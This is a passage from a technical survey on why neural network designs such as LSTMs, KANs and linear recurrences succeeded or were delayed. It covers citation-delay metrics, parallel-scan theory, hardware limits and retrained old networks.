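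The neural Turing machine, from a 2014 paper by Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka, connects a neural network to a table of numbers that the network can read and change. After training on sequences of up to 20 items, it could copy much longer ones. But it was difficult to train and had to work step by step. In 2017, the transformer offered a simpler way to look up information.

The neural Turing machine did not spread, but the later Gated DeltaNet-2 writes to memory in a similar way. The neural Turing machine erases part of a memory location and then adds new content, with separate settings for the two operations. Gated DeltaNet-2 also sets them separately. If that layer becomes widely used, a historian could reasonably count the neural Turing machine as a partial revival instead of a failure.

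### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, are a 2024 design based on a 1957 theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov, to which Vladimir Arnold also contributed. According to the theorem, additions and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of $n$ variables on a bounded region:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{q=0}^{2n}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\varphi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big)$$

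Multiplication is a simple example of the principle, because $xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$ uses only sums and squares. In general, though, the theorem's inner functions can be extremely jagged. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio argued in 1989 that this made the theorem irrelevant to neural networks.

Ziming Liu and colleagues got around the objection in 2024 by using smooth curves and allowing more than two layers. Each connection in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) has a curve that training can reshape, instead of the single weight used in an ordinary network. The curve is usually a B-spline, which consists of short polynomial pieces joined together. Liu's group reported that small KANs matched or beat larger ordinary networks at fitting formulas.

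Whether a KAN outperforms an ordinary network depends largely on what the experimenter holds equal. In *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024), KANs did better than ordinary networks with a similar number of parameters, often by several percentage points, but they also used more operations. In *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), a KAN with 813,000 parameters needs 52.9 million FLOPs, 32 times as many as the 1.63 million needed by an ordinary network with 818,000 parameters.

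In 2024, Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang compared KANs with ordinary networks, controlling for both parameters and FLOPs. The ordinary networks generally did better on images, text, sound and standard machine-learning tasks, while KANs did better only at representing formulas. When the researchers gave the ordinary network B-spline curves, which KANs already use, it matched or beat the KAN at representing formulas as well.

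Work from 2026 has not restored the early advantage, but KANs still do well on some small problems. In *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), a KAN learned to cube numbers with an average squared error of 15, compared with 2,600 for an ordinary network, and used less than 1 percent of the computation. That task suits KANs unusually well because the pieces of a typical B-spline are cubic curves. In a more practical test from the same study, predicting daily minimum temperatures, the KAN's error was 1.4, compared with 7.1 for the ordinary network, with about the same amount of computation.

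On a larger engineering problem, *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found the ordinary network slightly but consistently more accurate, but the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) reports that a B-spline KAN needs about six times as many operations as an ordinary network of the same width and depth, so a KAN has to be much smaller to be worthwhile. The study mentions a KAN with 31 curves that beat an ordinary network with four layers of 300 units on one task, though a much smaller ordinary network might have done as well.

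Software is a further obstacle. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) reports that two KAN variants needed about as many FLOPs as the ordinary layer, to within about 1 percent, but ran several times slower because nobody had written efficient code for their curves. Better code could fix the speed but would not improve accuracy, and the matched comparisons show KANs to be more accurate only on a narrow range of tasks.

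### Papers that wake up late

Citation data offer a way to look for delays without picking famous examples by hand. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a "beauty coefficient" that measures how long a paper went unnoticed and how strongly interest then rose. Let $c_t$ be the number of citations a paper receives in year $t$ after publication, and $t_m$ the year of its peak. Draw a straight line $\ell_t$ from the first year's count to the peak. The coefficient adds up how far the paper falls below that line:

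$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max(1,c_t)},\qquad \ell_t=c_0+\frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t$$

Here is an invented paper that peaks at ten citations in its fifth year:

| Year after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Straight line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Contribution to $B$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Its coefficient is 14. A paper whose citations grew steadily by two a year would score zero. Early citations lower the score sharply because they increase the denominator. A hypothetical paper with no citations for 20 years and then 100 in one year would score 950. With five citations a year during those 20 years, it would score only about 180. The measure therefore misses designs that researchers kept citing but seldom built.

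Ke and colleagues computed the coefficient for 22 million papers and found a continuous range of scores, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and normal papers. In a smaller study, *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (2004), Glänzel and Garfield had argued that real examples were rare, but how rare they are depends on the cutoff. Chance does not explain the high scores. When Ke's team randomly reshuffled citations among physics papers while preserving their chronological order, no paper scored above 30, whereas one paper scored 1,722 in the actual data.

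Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way to summarize data with fewer numbers, has one of the highest scores in science for delayed recognition. It began to attract wide attention in 2002. Most of the top papers owed their late success to other fields, and about 80 percent of the top thousand received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Kalman's equations and the delta rule similarly moved between fields, from engineering to language models.

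*Sleeping beauties in Computer Science* (Dey, Roy and colleagues, 2017) used a simpler test. A paper counted as a sleeping beauty if its smoothed yearly citations stayed below a fifth of their later peak for ten years. Of 178,383 papers with at least 20 citations, 5,086 (2.85 percent) qualified. Machine learning and pattern recognition accounted for about 5 percent of these, and algorithms and theory for 32 percent. The total depends heavily on the test. Two other published methods gave totals of 38,570 and 169,209 for the same collection, the second of which is 95 percent of the papers.

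Both studies use citations only up to 2011, a year before AlexNet, so they miss the period in which most of the neural network designs came back. Hu, Chen and Cui (2023), in *Identifying Potential Sleeping Beauties Based on Dynamic Time Warping Algorithm*, followed highly cited artificial intelligence papers until 2019 and compared each paper's citation curve with that of a 1905 paper by Einstein. They reported 52 or 262 sleeping beauties, but these are the closest 1 and 5 percent of 5,245 papers, so the counts don't measure how common delayed recognition is. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) adapts the coefficient to statistics papers and picks out the 1996 paper on the lasso, a method that machine-learning researchers also use.

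Even a complete citation count would not reliably measure how widely a design is used. The journal Nature found that the 1997 LSTM paper was the tenth most cited work of 2023, years after transformers had replaced the LSTM in most language processing.

### What the list leaves out

The table of delays contains only designs that somebody tried again. If nobody has retried an old design, the table can't show whether it would work well today. The number of known revivals therefore doesn't show what share of old designs is worth retrying, or how many good ones remain untried. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) has the same problem. It estimates that about one in a thousand papers with few early citations later becomes a sleeping beauty. That is the rate at which researchers rediscover papers, and the share that deserves rediscovery could be much higher.

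The list of failures is also selective. Capsule networks and neural Turing machines are well known partly because prominent researchers proposed them. Many less famous designs probably failed when someone retried them, and researchers seldom publish such results. Five successes against four failures is therefore weak evidence of the odds that the next old idea will succeed.

Disputed dates add to the uncertainty. If Amari's 1972 paper counts as the first Hopfield network, the link to attention took 48 years instead of 38. Schmidhuber calls the method of least squares, published in 1805, the first neural network because it fits the same weighted sum by minimizing the same squared error. By that standard, the delta rule's delay would be about 220 years instead of 65.

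Which designs count as revived also depends on when the list is made. In 2005, a similar list would have shown convolutional networks as a specialized tool for reading checks and Boltzmann machines as a failure. By 2010, Boltzmann machines would have looked like the more successful revival.

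## What theory says about why recurrent networks had to wait

We can partly answer mathematically whether recurrent networks would have succeeded earlier, because there are limits on how fast any parallel computer can run them and how much they can remember. Case histories can't answer this for any design, because nobody can rerun the 1990s with different choices.

### The sequential bottleneck

An ordinary recurrent network computes $h_t=\tanh(w\,h_{t-1}+u\,x_t)$. Two steps together give

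$$h_2=\tanh\big(w\tanh(w\,h_0+u\,x_1)+u\,x_2\big)$$

No simpler formula gives the same result for every starting state $h_0$, so processing a text of $T$ items takes $T$ consecutive steps. According to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), the number of operations that must run one after another is proportional to the text's length for a recurrent layer and constant for attention. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) describes this sequential work as the primary constraint on training large models.

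An H100 GPU can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. A recurrent step on a single text performs only one operation per byte, because each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition. So by a rough calculation, the chip uses at most 0.3 percent of its capacity if it reloads the weights at every step. In a transformer layer, the chip can load each weight once and apply it to every item in the text.

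The usual remedy is to train on many texts at once. With 64 texts, the ceiling rises to about 22 percent. Martin and Cundy (2017) note in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* that large batches need more memory, that the network updates its weights less often, and that it tends to do worse on new examples. The memory problem is worst for long texts, one of the reasons Vaswani and colleagues gave for abandoning recurrence. Their transformer could set a translation record after twelve hours of training on eight GPUs.

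Poor software accounted for some of the slowness. *FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) kept the weights in the chip's fastest memory between steps. Its code still ran the steps in order, but it was up to 50 times as fast as a plain version in PyTorch, a common programming library. That comparison overstates the gain for most users, because Nvidia already supplied well-optimized LSTM code.

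### The parallel scan

A linear recurrence has no such bottleneck. Its rule is $h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+b_t$, where $a_t$ and $b_t$ can depend on the current item but not on the previous state. Two steps then combine into one:

$$h_2=a_2(a_1h_0+b_1)+b_2=(a_2a_1)\,h_0+(a_2b_1+b_2)$$

Applying the pair $(a_2a_1,\;a_2b_1+b_2)$ gives the same result as applying both steps in order. A processor can therefore combine steps 501 and 502 before the state at step 500 is available.

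Here are four steps, starting from $h_0=1$:

| Step | $(a,b)$ | State, computed in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 3 × 3 + 0 = 9 |
| 3 | (1, 4) | 1 × 9 + 4 = 13 |
| 4 | (2, 5) | 2 × 13 + 5 = 31 |

With several processors, two rounds of combining are enough. In the first round, one processor combines steps 1 and 2 into (6, 3) while another combines steps 3 and 4 into (2, 13). In the second round, a processor combines those two results into (2 × 6, 2 × 3 + 13) = (12, 19). Applying this to the starting state gives 12 + 19 = 31, as before. A spare processor can also use the second round to combine (6, 3) with step 3 into (6, 7), which gives the third state, 13.

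Each round doubles the number of steps that one pair can cover, so a sequence of $T$ items takes $\log_2 T$ rounds, rounded up. That is 10 rounds for 1,024 items and 20 for about a million. Mamba uses this parallel scan.

The scan does more arithmetic in total than the step-by-step method. With $p$ processors, each one handles a stretch of $T/p$ items, and the results then combine in about $\log_2 p$ rounds. Martin and Cundy's cost estimates imply a speedup of

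$$\frac{T}{3\,(T/p+\log_2 p)}$$

For 65,536 items and 3,200 processors, about the most a GPU offered in 2017, the formula gives a speedup of 680. With one processor it gives one third, so the scan would take three times as long as the ordinary method.

Larger states also add computation. If the state is a list of $n$ numbers and $a$ is a full matrix, applying one step takes about $n^2$ multiplications, but combining two steps takes about $n^3$. For $n=100$, that is a hundredfold increase. Martin and Cundy avoided this increase by using only diagonal matrices, which multiply each number in the state by its own factor. *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) instead divides the state into small blocks, so the network only has to multiply small matrices.

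### From 1980 to 2018

Richard Ladner and Michael Fischer published a parallel scan algorithm in 1980. In a November 1990 report, Guy Blelloch showed that the method works for linear recurrences. Martin and Cundy seem to have been the first to train recurrent networks with it, in work released in 2017 and published at a conference in 2018.

Their measurements suggest that most of the wait was unavoidable for text. The table compares the speed of the scan with that of a step-by-step program for the same recurrence on the same GPU. A value below one means the scan was slower. The last column is for a network built from Simple Recurrent Units, a linear design from 2017.

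| Items in the sequence | Speedup of the recurrence alone | Speedup of the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| 4,096 | 2.94 | 1.38 |
| 65,536 | 41.8 | 9.21 |

Most sentences are only a few dozen words long, so the scan would have slowed down a translation system even in 2017. The scan could have helped earlier with long signals such as raw sound, but probably not before Nvidia opened its GPUs to general programs in 2006.

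But linear recurrences were useful even without the scan. Two of them ran about ten times as fast as Nvidia's LSTM code, according to their designers, while still going step by step. Their gates, like the mLSTM's, don't read the previous output, so a program can compute all the gates at once and do only a little arithmetic in order. David Balduzzi and Muhammad Ghifary had found in 2016 that linear versions of the LSTM generated text about as well as the usual ones. Since researchers were already stacking LSTM layers for speech recognition in 2013, about three years of this delay look avoidable.

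Martin and Cundy also built a linear version of the LSTM, whose gates depend on a running average of past inputs instead of the previous output. On a memory test from the 1997 LSTM paper, it learned six to ten times as fast as Nvidia's LSTM. It also learned, in 9.7 hours on average, to remember the first item in a sequence of about a million, while the standard LSTM had not learned to do this after several days. At least for this task, the LSTM did not need the nonlinear dependence on its previous output that made it slow.

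### What a linear recurrence cannot track

Other tasks do seem to need that link. Suppose five balls lie in a row and a text lists a series of swaps. The order of the swaps matters. Swapping the balls in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, moves the first ball to position 3, while the opposite order moves it to position 2. An ordinary recurrent network can keep the current arrangement in its state and update it after each swap.

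Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that, if a widely believed conjecture about circuits holds, S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for texts of every length. Transformers have the same limitation. Tracking chess moves can be equally hard if the notation gives only each move's starting and ending squares.

The proof compares the networks with circuits made of gates that count their inputs. A circuit with a fixed number of layers of such gates can multiply a long list of numbers. Mamba needs little more than that, because its matrices are diagonal and multiplying them only requires multiplying single numbers. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, so it needs only powers of that matrix, which such circuits can also compute. But David Barrington had shown in 1989 that tracking shuffles of five objects is as hard as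 any problem in a class that is thought to require deeper circuits. If Mamba could track such shuffles, circuits with a fixed number of layers could solve every problem in that class, and the conjecture that they can't would be false.

The argument doesn't cover shuffles of four objects, because they break down into a fixed number of simpler counting problems. In experiments, however, Mamba, S4 and transformers needed more layers for those too as the sequences grew, while an ordinary recurrent network needed one layer at every length tested. Networks can therefore learn much less in practice than theory allows.

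There are ways around the limit. A language model can write down the arrangement after each swap, which adds a sequential step each time; *M$^2$RNN* (2026) notes that the result for transformers applies only without such written reasoning. Another way is to use richer matrices. With $\beta=2$ and the key $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the delta rule's factor on the old memory is

$$I-2kk^{\top}=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

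This matrix swaps two entries, and any shuffle is a series of swaps. Mamba-3's rotations are less powerful. They are enough to solve parity, but rotations in a plane give the same result in any order, so the 2024 argument probably still applies to them.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out how much parallel speed each kind of network gives up for these abilities. The table gives the paper's estimates for texts of 64,000 to a million items, again assuming standard conjectures. In the graph task, a network reads a sorted list of one-way links, with at most one leaving each point, and decides whether the links lead from one given point to another.

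| Layer | Minimum parallel time, relative to a transformer | Tracks five balls | Solves the graph task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, S4, Mamba | about 1 | no | no |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | about 3 | yes | no |
| Nonlinear recurrence | 16 to 20 | yes | yes |

The last row is low, even for a network that runs one step at a time, because the steps can in principle be combined. If a state can have only $M$ values, each step can be written as a table with $M$ rows that gives the next state for each old one. Two such tables combine into one, just as two pairs do in a scan. But a 20-bit state already needs about a million rows, and a state of a thousand 32-bit numbers would need $2^{32{,}000}$ rows. Practical attempts to train nonlinear networks in parallel use repeated linear approximations instead.

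Merrill and colleagues tested the graph prediction by training networks on graphs of up to 100 points. On graphs of up to 300 points, the nonlinear network stayed almost perfect, while the transformer and all the linear networks did much worse. Researchers don't yet know whether this ability is worth the lost speed in a language model. According to Lahoti and colleagues, simpler matrices made state-space models worse at tracking but largely preserved their performance on language.

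### What a fixed-size memory cannot copy

Nonlinearity does not help a network that has run out of memory. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, considered a network that reads a random string and then has to repeat it. Once it has read the string, its output depends only on its memory. A memory of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values, so it can lead to at most $2^b$ different answers. With $D$ possible items in each of $L$ positions, there are $D^L$ strings, and so

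$$\text{share copied correctly}\;\le\;\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

A 10-bit memory can hold 1,024 different values, but there are 17,576 three-letter strings, so a recurrent network with that memory can copy at most 5.8 percent of them, however it updates the memory. This bound applies to LSTM, Mamba and delta-rule layers alike.

For real networks the bound is high. A thousand 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,000 items from a vocabulary of 50,000. Mamba fails on strings much shorter than its memory could hold. When Jelassi and colleagues trained networks to copy strings of up to 50 letters, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded that length. A transformer with a suitable way of marking positions copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

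To copy a string, a transformer searches the original for the last few letters it has written and outputs the letter that followed them. Two layers are provably enough for this. In tests, accuracy dropped when the strings contained repeated sequences of five or more letters, which suggests that the trained network was matching about five letters at a time.

The difference also appeared in ordinary language models. Given a phone book of at least 70 entries and then a name, a transformer with 410 million weights found the number more often than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text in general. In a related test with strings of letters, Mamba did very well when the question came before the text, because it could then pick out the answer and ignore the rest.

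A recurrent network can overcome the copying limit only with a larger memory or by rereading the text, which is why Jelassi and colleagues recommended hybrids with some form of attention. The transformer's growing memory uses a lot of computing resources, but it is close to the smallest possible for exact copying.

### The hardware lottery

These results make it possible to test Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery. Hooker argues that when some ideas win because of hardware, other good ideas look like failures, which delays progress. Hooker also argues that specialized chips make it increasingly costly to try ideas that don't suit them.

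This account partly explains why the transformer replaced the LSTM. On a computer with one very fast processor, the transformer would have lost its advantage in training speed, and having to compare every pair of items in a long text would have been a disadvantage. But the LSTM would still have been worse at copying, so hardware was not the only reason.

State-space models fit the theory better, since simplifying their state matrix for efficiency left them unable to solve parity until Mamba-3 restored that ability. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, on tridao.me, says Mamba-2 was designed on the assumption that training speed was the main bottleneck. It reports that demand has since shifted toward generating text.

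Hardware does not explain every delay, though. Linear recurrences suited GPUs for about a decade before researchers took much interest in them.

The best objection to Hooker is that the winning methods were not arbitrary. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), an essay on beren.io, argues that successful methods adapt general principles of intelligence to the hardware, and that physics largely determines what the hardware can be. Fetching a weight from memory takes far more time and energy than the arithmetic done with it. Any chip with that imbalance favors methods that use each weight many times once it is loaded, which a nonlinear recurrence cannot do on a single text. The writer admits to stating the case more strongly than he or she believes it.

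The objection works well for parallel computation in general, but less well for particular designs. The essay itself says the brain, which keeps memory and computation together, relies on recurrence where GPU-based systems use very deep networks. That supports Hooker's claim that different hardware would favor different methods. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers also influence what chipmakers build. Their influence makes a method's success depend less on luck, but it can also entrench the method that already dominates. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which might prove better in the long run.

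### Which delays the hardware forced

Hardware prevented the original LSTM from competing with transformers in large language models. If the standard conjectures hold, no algorithm can match a transformer's parallel speed when running the LSTM's nonlinear recurrence on long texts, and adding processors widens the gap.

For linear recurrences, hardware explains the wait until about 2006. After that, the short texts of the time made the scan unattractive, but the simpler step of computing all the gates at once could still have helped.

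The forget gate, the ReLU and the delta rule in small networks did not have to wait for faster hardware. No hardware could have removed the copying limit, but that limit did not force a delay, because researchers were already adding attention to recurrent networks before 2017.

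## Old networks retrained with modern methods

Several researchers have trained old network designs with later methods, data or computers to measure how well they would have performed with better training. Limits on parallel speed and memory show only which networks hardware held back. These retests are the closest thing to an experiment on what a design lacked in its own time. Their main limit is that experimenters use knowledge nobody had when the design was new, so a good result shows that the design could have worked, but not that anyone at the time could have found out how.

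### The 1989 digit reader

Karpathy's 2022 rerun of LeCun's zip-code network is especially useful because Karpathy varied the methods and the data separately. The network had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. In 1989, training for 23 passes through the images took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop did it in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast.

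Karpathy believed the original images were lost, so the rerun used MNIST digits shrunk to the old size. The 1989 paper also left out some details, such as the exact wiring between two of the layers, which Karpathy had to guess. The rebuilt network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in 1989. Karpathy then added modern methods one after another:

| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the images | Test errors |
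|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy, a different measure of error | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a modern optimizer | 23 | 72 |
| Random shifts of each image by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, and ReLUs instead of hyperbolic tangents | 80 | 32 |

The ReLU contributed little to the improvement. Karpathy found no substantial gain when he added it to the original network without the other changes, so digit-recognition networks would probably have been only slightly better if they had adopted the ReLU earlier.

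In a separate test, Karpathy enlarged the training set to 50,000 images:

| Test errors | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

Together, modern methods and extra data removed 58 errors. Modern methods removed 50 if they came first and 30 if the extra data came first, an average of 40. Extra data removed 28 if it came first and 8 if it came second, an average of 18. By these averages, about 70 percent of the gain came from modern methods and 30 percent from data. But one of the modern methods, random shifts, could also count as data, because it makes more examples out of the same pictures. It alone removed 29 errors. Adding those to the 8 that extra data removed when it came second would credit data with 37 of the 58.

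Both improvements would have required long training runs in 1989. The modern methods needed almost four times as much training as the original run, which would have taken nearly 12 days on the Sun workstation. Training on the larger dataset with plain methods took 100 passes through 50,000 images. This was about 30 times as much work as the original run and would have taken three months on the workstation.

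Some of the modern methods could have been used in 1989. Shifting an image requires no new mathematics, and LeCun's group was training on distorted digits by 1998. AdamW and dropout, however, came only in the 2010s. Slow computers also made better methods harder to find, since twenty trial runs that take half an hour on Karpathy's laptop would have taken two months in 1989. Karpathy concluded that even with today's methods, a researcher in 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

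Dan Cireşan and colleagues had run a simpler retest in 2010. They trained plain fully connected networks on a GPU with distorted copies of the MNIST digits and set a record on that dataset. So slow computers and too few training examples had been the main limits on digit recognition, even for the oldest kind of multilayer network.

### ResNet-50 with a new recipe

By 2021, vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, had become strong rivals to convolutional networks. Researchers often compared new designs with ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network from 2015, but usually took its score from older papers that had used weaker training recipes. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the network the same and improved only the recipe. They used stronger data augmentation, such as blending two images and training the network to identify the contents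 of both. The table gives the share of ImageNet images for which the network's first guess was right. The arithmetic column is a rough estimate based on the number of training passes and the size of the training images.

| Recipe | Passes | Training image size | Arithmetic, relative to the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 75.3% |
| Short | 100 | 160 × 160 | 0.6 | 78.1% |
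| Medium | 300 | 224 × 224 | 3.3 | 79.8% |
| Long | 600 | 224 × 224 | 6.7 | 80.4% |

The long recipe took 110 hours on four GPUs. The short one took 15 hours and beat the original by 2.8 points with less computation, so more than half of the improvement needed no extra computation. In 100 runs of the medium recipe with different random starts, accuracy always fell between 79.5 and 80.0 percent, so luck doesn't explain the gains.

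The benefit was smaller on other tasks. After further training on photographs of cars, the network trained with the long recipe scored 92.7 percent, and one with standard ImageNet training scored 92.5. On photographs of plant and animal species, the scores were 73.9 and 73.2. Part of the improvement may therefore be specific to ImageNet.

Wightman and colleagues also showed that the choice of training recipe can change which design scores higher. They tuned one 300-pass recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. With the ResNet-50 recipe, ResNet-50 scored 79.9 percent and DeiT-S 79.6. With the DeiT-S recipe, DeiT-S scored 80.4 percent and ResNet-50 79.2. Using the same recipe for both networks is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. When each network is trained with the recipe tuned for it, the transformer leads by half a point.

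### ConvNeXt

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) changed the architecture as well, one step at a time. They compared their network with the smallest Swin transformer, which restricts attention to small windows of the image and scored 81.3 percent. Their final network, ConvNeXt, uses about as much arithmetic as Swin and has no attention.

| Step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with standard training | 76.1% |
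| Modern recipe, 300 passes | 78.8% |
| More layers in the third stage, and a first layer that cuts the image into patches | 79.5% |
| Filters that each read a single feature map, in wider layers | 80.5% |
| Rearranged blocks with 7-by-7 filters instead of 3-by-3 | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions, such as the ReLU, between layers | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalization steps, of a different kind | 81.5% |
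| Separate layers for shrinking the feature maps | 82.0% |

The training recipe accounts for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained. The share due to training is probably larger, because *ResNet strikes back* brought an unmodified ResNet-50 to 79.8 percent with a 300-pass recipe, which would leave only 2.2 points for the architecture.

Liu and colleagues borrowed the changes from vision transformers, but they point out that researchers had already studied each one separately in convolutional networks over the previous decade, though never all together. By about 2017, there was enough computing power to train the final network. By a rough estimate, one training run takes about $10^{19}$ FLOPs, less than half of what Vaswani and colleagues used for their larger transformer that year. The training images had been available even longer. Researchers lacked only the knowledge of which changes to combine,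 and finding that out took many training runs.

The result also held for larger networks. After training on 14 million pictures, a large ConvNeXt scored 87.5 percent, and the Swin transformer of the same size scored 87.3 percent. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues reported that convolutional networks could match vision transformers when both were trained with much more computation.

### Tuned LSTMs

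Weak baselines had also misled researchers who compared language models. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested the LSTM against two newer designs that had reportedly beaten it. One was the recurrent highway network, which passes its state through several highway layers at each time step. The other was a cell that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates.

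Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same number of weights and used a tuning program to choose the learning rate, the amount of dropout and a few other settings. The program tried about 1,500 combinations for one of the LSTMs. The table shows perplexity on two collections of text for networks with about 24 million weights. Lower perplexity is better, and the researchers considered a difference of 1.0 reliable.

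| Design | Penn Treebank, best earlier result at similar size | Penn Treebank, tuned | Wikitext-2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Cell from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The tuned LSTM beat both newer designs on both collections. On a third, which tests how well a model predicts single characters, it tied with the highway network. In 2014, an LSTM with 24 million weights had scored 78.4 on Penn Treebank, so the score improved by about 20 points in three years. Better dropout accounted for about six of these points. Another five came from using the same weights to represent words at the input and output, a small change to the architecture.

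Melis and colleagues couldn't rule out that their setup favored LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the newer designs had already been tuned more thoroughly by their inventors. Their experiment shows that, in the year the transformer appeared, published results greatly understated what an LSTM could do. No transformer was included, so whether the LSTM could have kept its place in language processing remains untested.

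### Solving all the time steps together

Some later retests made recurrent networks faster by removing the nonlinear step from one state to the next. The Linear Recurrent Unit (Antonio Orvieto and colleagues, 2023) and the minimal LSTM (Leo Feng and colleagues, 2024) both have a linear recurrence. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues point out in *ParaRNN* (2025) that the minimal LSTM applies nonlinear functions only outside the recurrence. Both designs can use a parallel scan, but they are closer to state-space models than to the LSTM of 1997.

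Danieli and colleagues, who work at Apple, kept the nonlinear recurrence and found a way to train it in parallel. Instead of computing the states in order, their method treats them all as unknowns in one system of equations, $h_t-f(h_{t-1},x_t)=0$, and solves it with Newton's method. The program first guesses every state. At each step it computes the residual $r_t=f(h_{t-1},x_t)-h_t$, which measures how badly the guess violates the equation, and the slope $f'(h_{t-1})$, which measures how strongly the new state depends on the old one. The correction $\delta_t$ to each state is then

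$$\delta_t=f'(h_{t-1})\,\delta_{t-1}+r_t$$

This recurrence is linear even though $f$ is not, so a parallel scan can compute all the corrections at once. The program adds them to the guesses and repeats the process until the states stop changing.

For example, the recurrence $h_t=1+\tfrac14 h_{t-1}^2$ with $h_0=0$ has slope $\tfrac12 h_{t-1}$. If the guess for each of $h_1$ through $h_4$ is 1, the residuals are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, and every slope after the first is 0.5. The corrections are therefore 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375.

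| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one round | 1 | 1.25 | 1.375 | 1.4375 |
| After two rounds | 1 | 1.25 | 1.39063 | 1.48340 |
| Computed in order | 1 | 1.25 | 1.39063 | 1.48346 |

The networks that Danieli and colleagues trained needed only three rounds of the method at both the start and the end of training. In the worst case, the method needs as many rounds as there are time steps, which would make it useless. For a text of 2,048 items, three scans of 11 stages each replace 2,048 consecutive steps. The backward pass needs only one scan, because backpropagation through a recurrent network is already linear. On long sequences, the new code ran up to 665 times as fast as a plain step-by-step program.

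Danieli and colleagues had to simplify the networks to make the method practical. When the state is a list of numbers, the slope is a full matrix, and the scan takes far more computation. They therefore let each memory cell read only its own previous values, whereas the gates of the original LSTM read the outputs of all the cells. Later layers mix the cells' outputs. The team made the same change to the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler 2014 relative of the LSTM.

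The components of this method are old. Newton's method dates from the 17th century, mathematicians have worked on solving differential equations in parallel across time since the 1960s, and the parallel scan was available by 1980. Danieli and colleagues say they were the first to combine Newton's method with a parallel scan for neural networks, in 2023. Both the scan and the combination could have helped with long signals well before they were useful for short sentences.

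### Classical cells with billions of weights

Danieli and colleagues trained their two networks alongside a transformer and Mamba-2 at four sizes. The table gives perplexity.

| Approximate number of weights | Training tokens | LSTM | GRU | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 10.5 billion | 18.40 | 18.56 | 17.00 | 16.49 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.90 | 12.26 |
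| 2.9 billion | 57.7 billion | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.97 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 138.4 billion | 9.16 | 9.19 | 9.55 | 8.62 |

At the largest size, both recurrent networks predicted text slightly better than the transformer, though Mamba-2 did better than them at every size. Each training step of the largest LSTM took 715 milliseconds, compared with 520 for the transformer. The models are too weak to compare their knowledge meaningfully. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, all of them scored between 23 and 27 percent, about what guessing would achieve.

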